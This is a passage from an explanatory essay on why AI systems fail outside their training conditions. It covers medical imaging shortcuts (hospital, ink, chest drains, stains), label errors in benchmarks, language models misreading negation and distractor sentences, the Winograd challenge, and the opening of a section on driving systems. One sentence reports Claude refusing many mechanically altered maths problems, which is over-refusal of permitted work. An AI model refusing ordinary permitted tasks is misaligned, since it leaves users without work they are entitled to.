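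A network trained to tell the hospitals apart was right about 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. It picked up the metal tokens that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but cropping them out would have changed very little, because the network could identify the hospital from most other parts of the picture. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 squares, about 36 of the squares were typically enough, each on its own, to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

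A hospital that trains a system only on its own scans can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

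A network can identify the hospital without using it to diagnose pneumonia. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) mentions medical networks that register a patient's age or sex without always letting it affect the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues tested the hospital's effect more directly by assembling groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on scans from those hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The amount of data had not changed, so the rise to 0.899 must have come from the clue the hospital provided.

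The fall in Indiana is less certain than the rise elsewhere, because only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. The hospitals also differed in how their scans were labeled, as well as in their patients. At Mount Sinai, a scan was labeled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which probably accounts for part of the 34.2%.

Doctors also consider the base rate, and they are right to suspect pneumonia more readily on a ward where it is common. But the staff of a ward already know how common it is there. They want a system to tell them which of their patients have it, and if the system's test score depends partly on recognizing the hospital, the score overstates how well it can do this.

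### Ink, drains and tissue stains

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious spot with purple surgical ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma-recognition network that was on the European market as an approved medical device. They used three sets of images, each covering 130 moles and melanomas. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores, so it flagged more harmless moles.

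The ink is some evidence, since it means a doctor was worried. But if a network relies on the ink, its output reflects that doctor's opinion, when the patient needs an independent one.

A network trained to detect collapsed lungs can learn to detect chest drains instead. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with a drain and 0.770 on those without. The network therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis, than on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

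Newer medical models show weaker signs of the same problem. Pedersen and colleagues examined MedCLIP, which learned from X-rays together with medical text. They left its image network unchanged and attached small classifiers at 17 points inside it to see where it became confident. The patterns resembled those that other researchers had produced with artificial shortcuts, but the AUC for collapsed lungs was only slightly higher with a drain (0.840) than without one (0.812). *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for editing real chest X-rays to show a chosen disease, suggests that leading diagnostic models may still use shortcuts. In breast ultrasound, *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vision transformer often gives the right diagnosis even though the parts of the image most closely tied to its answer lie outside the lump. The evidence for this is mostly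 a set of example images.

The strongest recent evidence comes from pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes to make cells visible. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains that hospitals differ in their dyes, scanners, surgical techniques and procedures. Several groups have trained large models on millions of small tissue pictures, called tiles. These models convert each tile into a list of numbers, which engineers use to build narrow systems, such as a detector for one cancer. Ideally, tiles with the same disease would get similar numbers whichever hospital they came from.

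*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (Edwin de Jong and colleagues, 2025) found that the similarity between image tiles depended more on biology than on the hospital in only one of ten models, and only slightly in that one. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Communications in June 2026) extended the comparison to 20 models and 34 medical centres. It gave each model a robustness score, which is higher when the tiles the model treats as similar share a type of tissue or cancer instead of a hospital. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust.

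A model can harm a patient by relying on where a tissue sample came from. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that called a clearly malignant sample healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples. No pathologist who looked at the tissue would clear it for that reason.

Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, tested whether models match tissue images by tissue type or by hospital. Each model had to pick which of two tiles was more similar to a reference tile. One showed the same type of tissue from a different hospital, and the other showed a different type from the same hospital. On lung cancer samples, five pathology models picked the same tissue type between 18% and 44% of the time, when guessing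 would have given 50%. When all three tiles came from a single hospital, the same models were right 63% to 69% of the time. The models could distinguish the tissues, but the hospital usually had more influence on their choices than the tissue type did.

Scores below 50% show more than poor accuracy, because random guessing would have scored about 50%. The test doesn't measure how often a model with such a score would mislead a pathologist, though, because every question makes the model choose between tissue and hospital, a choice that is much rarer in ordinary use.

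### Why rare cases are common

Any one kind of rare case is unlikely to turn up, but there are so many kinds that some turn up all the time. There are so many because conditions can occur together. A chest X-ray may show a pacemaker, a curved spine, an old fracture or a patient who moved. Twenty such yes-or-no conditions make more than a million combinations, and no hospital has X-rays of them all.

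How much data would it take to cover them? If a case is of kind $i$ with probability $p_i$, the chance that $n$ training examples include none of that kind is $(1-p_i)^n$. The share of future cases that belong to kinds missing from the training data is then, on average,

$$U(n)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

Suppose that rare kinds of case fall into four groups. Each kind in the first group turns up once in 10,000 cases, and each kind in the others turns up once in 100,000, once in a million or once in ten million. Each group makes up 2% of all cases, so the first group has 200 kinds and the last has 200,000. With 100,000 training examples, about 4.5% of future cases are of a kind missing from the training data. With a million examples, the figure is about 2.5%, and with ten million it is about 0.7%. Each reduction of roughly two percentage points takes ten times as much data as the one before.

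Engineers can estimate the share of new cases that will be of kinds missing from the training data, even without knowing how probable each kind is. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good showed that this share roughly equals the share of training examples that are the only one of their kind. If 3% of the training examples are one of a kind, about 3% of new cases will be of kinds missing from the data. This holds only for new cases from the same source, so the share can be larger when a system is moved to another hospital.

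A system can rarely learn from a single example. Pedersen and colleagues trained theirs on 69,122 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection of over 160,000 chest X-rays. Only 248 of the training images showed a collapsed lung, and 29 of those came from one of the two makes of scanner. The test set had four from that make. A system that recognised three of those four could have a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, so four images are far too few to measure how well it does on such patients.

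People can often handle a new kind of case without having seen examples of it. A radiologist who has never seen a pacemaker on the right side of the chest will still recognise one there, because she knows what a pacemaker is for. The arithmetic therefore supports Marcus and Davis's claim that data can never cover everything, but incomplete data are a special difficulty only for a system that has to learn each kind of case separately. The same arithmetic applies to rare situations on the road.

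### When the labels are wrong

If 6% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a system that is right 98% of the time will score about 92%, and roughly three quarters of its answers marked wrong will be correct.

A label error rate of 6% is realistic. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten of the most widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged examples whose labels conflicted with the predictions of a trained network. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, or only a sample of them for the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

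On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ran from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches. For the ImageNet pictures that most researchers use as a test set, it was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000. Nobody checked the examples that the program had not flagged, so the true rates are probably higher. However, the labels counted as wrong include ambiguous cases. Most workers agreed on the program's suggested label instead for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet pictures. In another 597, they saw both the originally labeled object and the suggested one, and they couldn't agree on most of the rest.

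Correcting the labels did not change how the networks ranked against each other on the whole test. But on the mislabelled pictures, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often, and the correct labels less often, than smaller ones did. This is because people's labelling mistakes follow patterns that a large network has the capacity to learn. For example, people are much more likely to call a tiger a cheetah than a CD player. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled ImageNet test pictures rose by six percentage points, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

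More training data can make up for random labelling errors, but not for consistent ones. If the people labelling pictures of moles make random slips one time in ten, nine in ten of the labels on any type of harmless mole are still right, and more pictures make that majority clearer. But if they always mistake one type of harmless mole for a melanoma, the network learns the same mistake from every new picture of that type.

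Medical image collections still contain errors that anyone could spot. Pedersen and colleagues found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in PadChest and a plain grey image in a collection from NIH. They also looked at five X-rays from the NIH collection labelled as having no drain and saw a drain in three. Another network had produced those labels. Five images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but faulty drain labels matter because researchers use such labels to check whether a network relies on drains.

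### When the world changes after training

Even accurate and complete data can go out of date. A hospital may buy a new scanner, the disease may become more or less common, or a new disease may appear with signs similar to those of an old one.

The COVID-19 pandemic brought a new disease and changed how common pneumonia was. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* tested a commercial system on X-rays of 948 patients who had come to emergency departments short of breath in 2020, and compared its answers with those of two radiologists. The system's AUC was 0.923. It caught 95.4% of the scans with signs of pneumonia and correctly cleared 66.0% of those without. By this measure, it still worked despite a new cause of pneumonia. The radiologists correctly identified only 50.6% of the COVID-19 cases as COVID-19.

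As with the gun detectors, how often a positive report is right depends on the base rate. When the system reported pneumonia, it was right 80.2% of the time, but the published figures imply that about 59% of the patients had signs of it. In a clinic where only 5% did, a system with the same error rates would be right about 13% of the time when it reported pneumonia. The two radiologists judged the same images as the system, so the study would not reveal an error that the images led all three to make.

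Another system did less well on later data. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Chicago network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic, and 0.67 on a set from the same institution that included patients up to the start of 2022.

The passage of time seems an unlikely cause of the drop, because the two periods overlap by almost eleven months. Chance in how the researchers split the first set into training and test patients could have contributed, which is presumably why they redrew the training set 200 times. Whatever the cause, the hospital could only have discovered the drop by testing the network again.

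### Does more data cure the problem?

Suppose someone wants to estimate from a collection of scans how common pneumonia is in a whole country. If the collection leans one way by an amount $b$, individual scans vary with variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $n$ independent scans, then

$$\text{average squared error}=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Collecting more scans from the same hospitals reduces random error but not the bias from which hospitals were included. If the true rate is 5% but the hospitals in the collection average 8%, chance shifts an estimate from 1,000 scans by about 0.9 percentage points. With 100,000 scans, chance shifts it by only 0.09 points, but the estimate is still three points too high.

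A network is far more complicated than an average, but the same distinction applies. In the example of hospitals A and B, a network that ignores the lungs has an AUC of 0.78 whether each hospital supplies 1,000 scans or a million. Scans that break the link between hospital and disease, such as pneumonia cases from B, would help.

Even so, one result in the table from Zech and colleagues favours more data. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, which was the best of the three scores there and higher than the 0.732 of the small group with equal pneumonia rates. Readers often take the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 as proof that pooling the hospitals backfired, but the pooled score of 0.931 was inflated. The network trained on both may well have been the best of them at an unfamiliar hospital, though with only 39 cases of pneumonia in Indiana, this is no more than a plausible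 reading.

Recent studies of pathology models have had mixed results on whether more training data helps. Across the 20 models that Kömen and colleagues tested, those with more training data tended to have a higher robustness index, with a correlation of 0.692. Among the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, those trained on over 100 million tiles did about as well as those trained on far fewer. Five models are too few to rule out a benefit, and the two studies used different tests. Larger collections may also help mainly when they come from more hospitals, which can't be determined from the correlation or the tile counts.

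Zhang and colleagues also ran their test on general-purpose models, which had no special training in pathology. On the lung samples, these models were right 47% to 59% of the time, which was better than any of the pathology models but not much better than guessing. On samples of breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, the best general-purpose model scored 73% and the best pathology model 64%. On a third set, the two groups scored almost the same. The researchers had told the general-purpose models to ignore staining, but one model still scored 67% on the lymph node samples without that instruction.

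The breadth of these models' training data does not seem to fully explain how well they did. The researchers also tested the image-processing parts of three of the models on their own, using the same method as for the pathology models. On the lung samples, these parts scored only 39% to 41%, lower than any of the complete models. They seem to encode the hospital as strongly as the specialised models do, while the complete models can partly disregard this when comparing tissues. This suggests that the errors come at least as much from how a system uses its data as from what the data contain.

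Adding data chosen to break a particular shortcut has worked better than adding data in general. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training aimed at differences in stain and scanner raised the robustness index of every pathology model tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, with little loss in ability to tell tissues apart. The scores tended towards about 0.9. In *RoentMod*, mixing edited X-rays with real ones during training improved the network on every disease tested, including on two collections from outside the training data. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained one network on a small, carefully chosen set without the shortcut, then used it to guide another as it learned from a large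 biased set. In many cases the second network did about as well as one trained on unbiased data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares further methods of this kind.

These successes mostly depend on someone identifying the shortcut, or at least on having some data without it. Engineers knew to target stains and scanners because pathologists had long known that these differ between laboratories. But nobody at Mount Sinai had thought of reversed colours until the researchers went through the images. Developers also cannot collect data on changes that have not happened yet. An archive of chest X-rays from 2018, however large, contains no cases of COVID-19.

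## Why do language systems built for one task misread plain sentences?

Missing examples are an even bigger problem in language than in medicine, because people constantly write sentences that nobody has written before. Readers understand them anyway by combining the meanings of familiar words. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, the language chapter of *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis argue that narrow language systems learn which words tend to occur together, but can't build a sentence's meaning from its parts and don't supply what the writer left unsaid.

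### Putting the parts together

Linguists call language compositional because the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and on how grammar combines them. Marcus and Davis's example is "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth". "Moon" and "earth" name two objects, "240,000 miles" names a length, and the structure of the sentence joins them into one claim:

$$\text{distance}(\text{moon},\text{earth})=240{,}000\text{ miles}$$

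Someone who can do this will also understand the sentence with "Mars" in place of "the moon", even if they have never seen that version before.

Some simple statistical systems represent each word as a list of numbers and add the lists up. "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor" contain the same words, so their totals are identical, and no later step can recover who got the money. Most neural networks for language do take in word order, but they have to learn from examples when it matters.

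In August 2018, Google Translate mistranslated the sentence "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays" into French. French uses *travaille* for a person who works and *fonctionne* for a machine that works. Google Translate chose *fonctionne*, even though the subject of "works" is the electrician, not the telephone mentioned right before it.

By March 2019, Google Translate got this sentence right. But the chapter reports that the old mistake came back when Marcus and Davis left out the full stop, put the sentence in brackets or replaced "electrician" with "engineer". None of these changes affects which verb is correct. These few examples can't establish an error rate, but they show that a system can translate one sentence correctly and still get a nearly identical one wrong.

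### The store that isn't Macy's

Negation is hard for a system that matches words. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, gives the example of a search for "the nearest department store that isn't Macy's", which is likely to bring up a list of Macy's stores.

Suppose a customer asks a simplified search engine for "a department store that isn't Macy's". The engine gives each shop's page one point for every important word it shares with the request. The page for Macy's gets three points, for "department", "store" and "Macy's", while the page for any other department store gets two. Macy's therefore comes first, even though the customer ruled it out, because the word "isn't" doesn't affect the score.

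A customer might ask for the nearest department store that isn't a Macy's. An ordinary database can easily handle this by listing the nearby department stores and removing every Macy's. Marcus and Davis object that deep learning was designed to avoid such operations. Statistics about the word "not" are little help, because people hardly ever describe a branch of Wendy's as "not McDonald's".

Someone sent Marcus a screenshot in which a user had asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the nearest fast food restaurant that was not McDonald's. Siri listed three restaurants, all of them McDonald's. A single screenshot can't show how often Siri made this mistake, but a hotel clerk would hardly ever make it.

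Other assistants also gave answers that were only related to the question. When the writer Mona Bushnell asked for directions to the nearest airport, Google Assistant offered travel agents, Microsoft's Cortana offered websites that sell airline tickets, and Siri gave directions to a seaplane base. WolframAlpha, a question-answering service, answered "No" when asked whether the singer Ella Fitzgerald was alive in 1960, because it treated the question as asking whether she is alive now. Deep learning can't explain that error, since WolframAlpha relies mainly on databases and hand-built methods. The error fits the older complaint that hand-written systems also fail outside the cases their builders foresaw.

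### What the words leave open

Ambiguous words also cause errors. Google Translate turned "Je mange un avocat pour le déjeuner" into "I eat a lawyer for lunch". The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and lawyers come up much more often in texts such as parliamentary records.

This is a base-rate problem like that of the gun detectors. To use invented numbers, suppose *avocat* means "lawyer" 200 times as often as it means "avocado", but *mange* ("eat") is 10,000 times as likely to appear with *avocat* when it means "avocado". Seeing *mange* then shifts the odds from 200 to 1 for "lawyer" to 50 to 1 for "avocado". A system that gives *mange* too little weight will still choose "lawyer". Better statistics would correct this error even if the system understood nothing about food.

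Marcus and Davis accept that statistics can resolve some ambiguities, but they argue that others require background knowledge. One of their examples is "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer". Grammatically, "she" could be either woman. Readers know it is the aunt because people don't answer their own calls, and because a writer who has just said Elsie made the call has no reason to add that she didn't answer it.

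Stories depend on everyday knowledge in almost every line. In Laura Ingalls Wilder's *Farmer Boy*, nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet and asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket. To understand why, a reader has to know that people keep wallets in their pockets, can lose them without noticing, and can check for them by touch.

In November 2018, Marcus and Davis gave this story to a leading question-answering model on the website of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The model correctly answered how much money was in the wallet and who owned it. But when they asked what was in the wallet, it answered "counted the money", and it named Mr. Thompson as the person who found the wallet.

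Rewording a question changed how well Google's Talk to Books answered it. The system searched 100,000 books for the twenty sentences closest in meaning to a question. Six of the twenty answers to "Who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver?" identified Judas. With "coins" instead of "pieces of silver", only two did, and with "sold out" also replacing "betrayed", none did.

Experiments from the same years counted errors of this kind under controlled conditions and compared them with people's.

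### One misleading sentence

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used SQuAD, a popular test with over 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a run of words from the paragraph. The best system at the time scored 84.7, and people scored 91.2.

These are F1 scores, which give partial credit. If $P$ is the share of the words in a given answer that belong to the correct one, and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that it includes, then

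$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and a system answers "quarterback John Elway", $P$ is 2/3, $R$ is 1, and the score is 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100.

Jia and Liang tested reading comprehension systems by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. They added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." This sentence doesn't answer the question, but the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

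A program wrote most of these sentences. It took the question, changed names, numbers and some other words so that it was about something else, and turned it into a statement with a made-up answer. Online workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer, which left up to five sentences per question. Jia and Liang either added one at random or tried them all and kept the one that lowered a system's score the most. The table gives the average F1 scores for 1,000 questions.

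| Who answered | Original paragraph | Random added sentence | Most harmful added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

People's score fell to 79.5 partly because of ordinary slips, since they had up to five chances to get each question wrong. When people missed a question they had first answered correctly, they took their new answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

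Adversarial images exploit a network's oversensitivity to small changes, but these systems were not sensitive enough. They treated a sentence about a different player in a different game as if it were about the player in the question.

Retraining helped less than it first appeared to. When Jia and Liang retrained one system with similar sentences added to its training paragraphs, its score against the most harmful sentences rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different made-up answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject names like Jeff Dean.

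### Systems that counted shared words

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined a simpler task, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" contains exactly the same words as "The judge was paid by the actor", but does not entail that the actor paid the judge.

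The researchers suspected that systems were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. The standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs favored this rule, which gave the right answer for 2,158 of the pairs where it applied and the wrong one for only 261. About half of those 261 had a negation in the first sentence alone, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A system could get these right with a second crude rule, that such a negation means a contradiction, without working out what either sentence means.

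McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test of 30,000 sentence pairs for which the word-matching rule, or a narrower version of it, always gives the answer "yes". That answer was correct for only half of the pairs. Under one narrower rule, a sentence implies any unbroken string of words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly imply "The actor danced". Under another, a sentence implies any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly imply "The artist slept".

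The 2019 paper "Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four systems trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All four did well on the standard test. On new pairs where the answer was "no", they were mostly right less than 10% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored about 84% on the standard test but 0% on pairs that swapped the two people, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

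People, too, found the new test harder than the standard one. Online participants got 76% right and three linguists averaged 97%. But the participants did about equally well whether the answer was "yes" (75%) or "no" (77%), so they evidently weren't matching words. Some of the sentences resemble ones known to mislead readers. In an earlier experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin.

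The fault seems to lie more in the systems' training data than in their design. Other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed but had not learned to use it for this task. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in their test to the training set, an increase of about 8%, most of the systems did very well. This is evidence against the view that such networks can't learn how grammar affects meaning.

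But the repair did not always carry over to new types of sentence. In one experiment, none of the passive sentences in the added pairs entailed the second sentence. BERT then scored 0% on passive sentences that did entail it. It had probably replaced one crude rule with another, that a passive sentence never entails the second sentence.

### A test of common sense that machines passed

Davis had helped to design a test that looked much harder to cheat. It was built on the Winograd schema, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history. The original example comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators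 a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators.

A program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as "pick the nearest noun", gives the same answer for both sentences, so on average it is right half the time. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that word associations could solve. For instance, they rejected "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

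At a competition in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a related set of pronoun problems, most of them from published books. In May 2019, a system built by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% on 273 Winograd sentences. By November, another system had reached 90.1%, while people score about 95%.

The successful systems started from networks trained to predict words in huge amounts of text. One way to use such a network is to replace the pronoun with each candidate noun in turn. For "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", the network calculates how probable the words "is too large" are after "because the trophy" and after "because the suitcase". The program, which contains no written rule about size or containers, then picks the more probable version.

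The sentence about Elsie and her aunt is half of a Winograd schema. *Rebooting AI* claimed that deep learning "can't even begin to tackle" such problems, but this was already wrong when the book came out in September 2019, between the two results.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Marcus, concede that the results contradicted their predictions. They had assumed that machines would need common sense to resolve these pronouns, as people do. But they conclude that the test was flawed, not that machines now have common sense. Word associations can solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people usually repair roofs, not trees. Other researchers found that scores fell significantly when they corrected for such clues, lenient scoring and the effects of training data.

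Some systems may also have been trained on the test sentences. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that one large collection of training text includes 58.2% of them.

Doubts about the test arose before machines passed it. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The designers had heard the objection and thought the test would withstand it.

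*WinoGrande* (2019) is a larger and harder version with 44,000 problems, filtered to remove many of the clues a machine could exploit. The best systems scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on the amount of training data, while people scored 94.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4 later scored 87.5%.

To see whether such scores depend on wording, Gevers and colleagues rephrased the problems so that the missing word came last. All ten models in their main comparison did worse. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Memorisation seemed to make little difference when they compared problems that had appeared in training data with problems that probably had not. But part of the drop may come from the scoring, which changed when the missing word moved. They compared the probabilities of the words after the gap in the original version, and of the candidate answers in the new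 one. The models were also older or less capable than GPT-4.

### The same kinds of sentence today

Today's general-purpose models routinely handle most of the language examples in the book. They can translate the sentence about the avocado, leave McDonald's off a list of restaurants, explain why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket and work out that Ella Fitzgerald was alive in 1960. This is limited evidence that the old weaknesses are gone, because the book and many discussions of its examples are probably in the models' training data. Tests with new sentences are more informative, and models still show the old weaknesses on some of them.

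*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) inserts "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into ordinary questions. A model that correctly answers "Paris" when asked which city is the capital of France should give a different answer when asked which city is not the capital. But the eight models tested changed their answers for only 28.9% to 62.6% of the questions. They included two current commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which also often repeated the original answer. Some repeated answers may be correct, because the model may have got the original question wrong. Still, a model that answers "Paris" to both questions makes much the same mistake as Siri did with McDonald's.

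People overlook words in odd questions too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although it was Noah. A fair comparison would need people's answers to the same negated questions.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy also differs greatly depending on whether a question expresses the same negation with a prefix or with the word "not". It cites Elkins and Chun's audit of ethical decisions, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the instruction contained a simple negation. In a narrow system that follows written safety rules, such an error could cause serious harm.

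Irrelevant details still mislead some models. *DAGGER* (2026) added them to mathematics problems in Bangla, a language with far less online text than English. Standard models, shown five worked examples first, lost up to 40.7 percentage points of accuracy, with the small model Qwen 2.5 (3B) falling the most, from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason at length lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and wrote about five times as much text. The most harmful details were about someone connected with the person in the problem, much like the sentences about the wrong quarterback. In examples from *BanglaMATH* (2025), two much larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, went wrong after a single irrelevant number was added.

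Rewording has a smaller effect than some headline figures suggest. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, scored 93.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, but only 38.2% if it had to be right under every phrasing of a problem. That second score would fall even if wording had no effect. A model that slips at random on 6.6% of questions would get fourteen phrasings of the same problem all right only about 38% of the time:

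$$0.934^{14}\approx 0.38$$

The score is therefore better evidence of inconsistency than of failure on most rewordings. Average losses are much smaller. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions, and rewording sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording changed the accuracy of 34 models but left their ranking largely the same.

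Altered text causes fewer errors in the best models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical alterations to the text of problems from the AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition. Leading commercial models mostly maintained their accuracy, except Claude, which refused many of the altered problems. Reasoning models with openly available weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% under some alterations. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested how models handle typing errors, changed spacing and rewording, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 was more robust on most benchmarks when it wrote out its reasoning.

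### Was the diagnosis wrong, or did the errors move?

The case against Marcus and Davis is strong on one point. They argued that systems that learn from word statistics could not resolve pronouns like the one in the sentence about Elsie, but such systems soon did, without being given a template for sentences about distance or a written fact about how phone calls work. McCoy and colleagues had shown that the same designs could do much better with different training data. To predict words well across a vast range of text, a network evidently has to learn a good deal about grammar and at least some regularities of the world the text describes.

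Someone who shares Marcus and Davis's doubts can reply that the errors have only moved to rarer inputs. "Not" is one of the most common words in English, but people seldom ask which city is not the capital of France or call a restaurant "not McDonald's". The problems in Bangla fit this pattern. A person who understands "not" can apply it to any question, however unusual, so a model that often fails to has arguably learned something narrower than the word's meaning.

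But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Mechanically altered competition problems must also be very rare in training data, and the leading models mostly solved them. If these models could only match familiar sentences, they should have failed. The diagnosis therefore underestimated what statistical learning can achieve, but it was right that a high score on ordinary sentences doesn't guarantee the right answer to a simple, unusual one.

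Marcus and Davis's diagnosis holds up better for narrow systems. They said that these systems lacked background knowledge, and much of the later improvement came from training on far more than a single task. That knowledge came from text, though, rather than from the built-in concepts they had called for. A system with broad early training can still misread plain sentences if its final training is narrow. BERT had learned from a huge amount of general text before it was trained on sentence pairs, but it still treated "The judge called the lawyer" as proof that the lawyer called the judge.

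## Why do cars and robots misread what is in front of them?

A driving system acts on its own reading of the road many times a second, usually before anyone can check it, whereas a person can check a doubtful translation before acting on it. Marcus and Davis's criticism that narrow systems label objects without understanding how those objects relate therefore bears directly on safety. Crash investigations are good evidence for assessing this criticism because driving systems record how they labelled an object and what they did next.

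### From sensors to brakes

A traditional driving system works in six stages. First, sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Detection picks out the parts of this data that belong to an object, and classification gives the object a label, such as "pedestrian". Tracking links sightings of the same object from one moment to the next. Prediction estimates where the object will go, and planning chooses the car's speed and path.

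Each stage works from the results of earlier ones, so a mistake can travel down the chain. If an object is now at position $x_t$ and was at $x_{t-\Delta}$ a short time $\Delta$ ago, the simplest prediction of its position after a further time $\tau$ is

$$\hat{x}_{t+\tau}=x_t+\tau\,\frac{x_t-x_{t-\Delta}}{\Delta}$$

A woman who is 6 metres to the left of a car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second will reach it in four seconds. The car's system can predict this from two sightings of her, but if the tracking stage loses the earlier one, the system can't calculate her speed. If the planner then treats her as standing still, the car will drive on, even though the planner itself may be working correctly.

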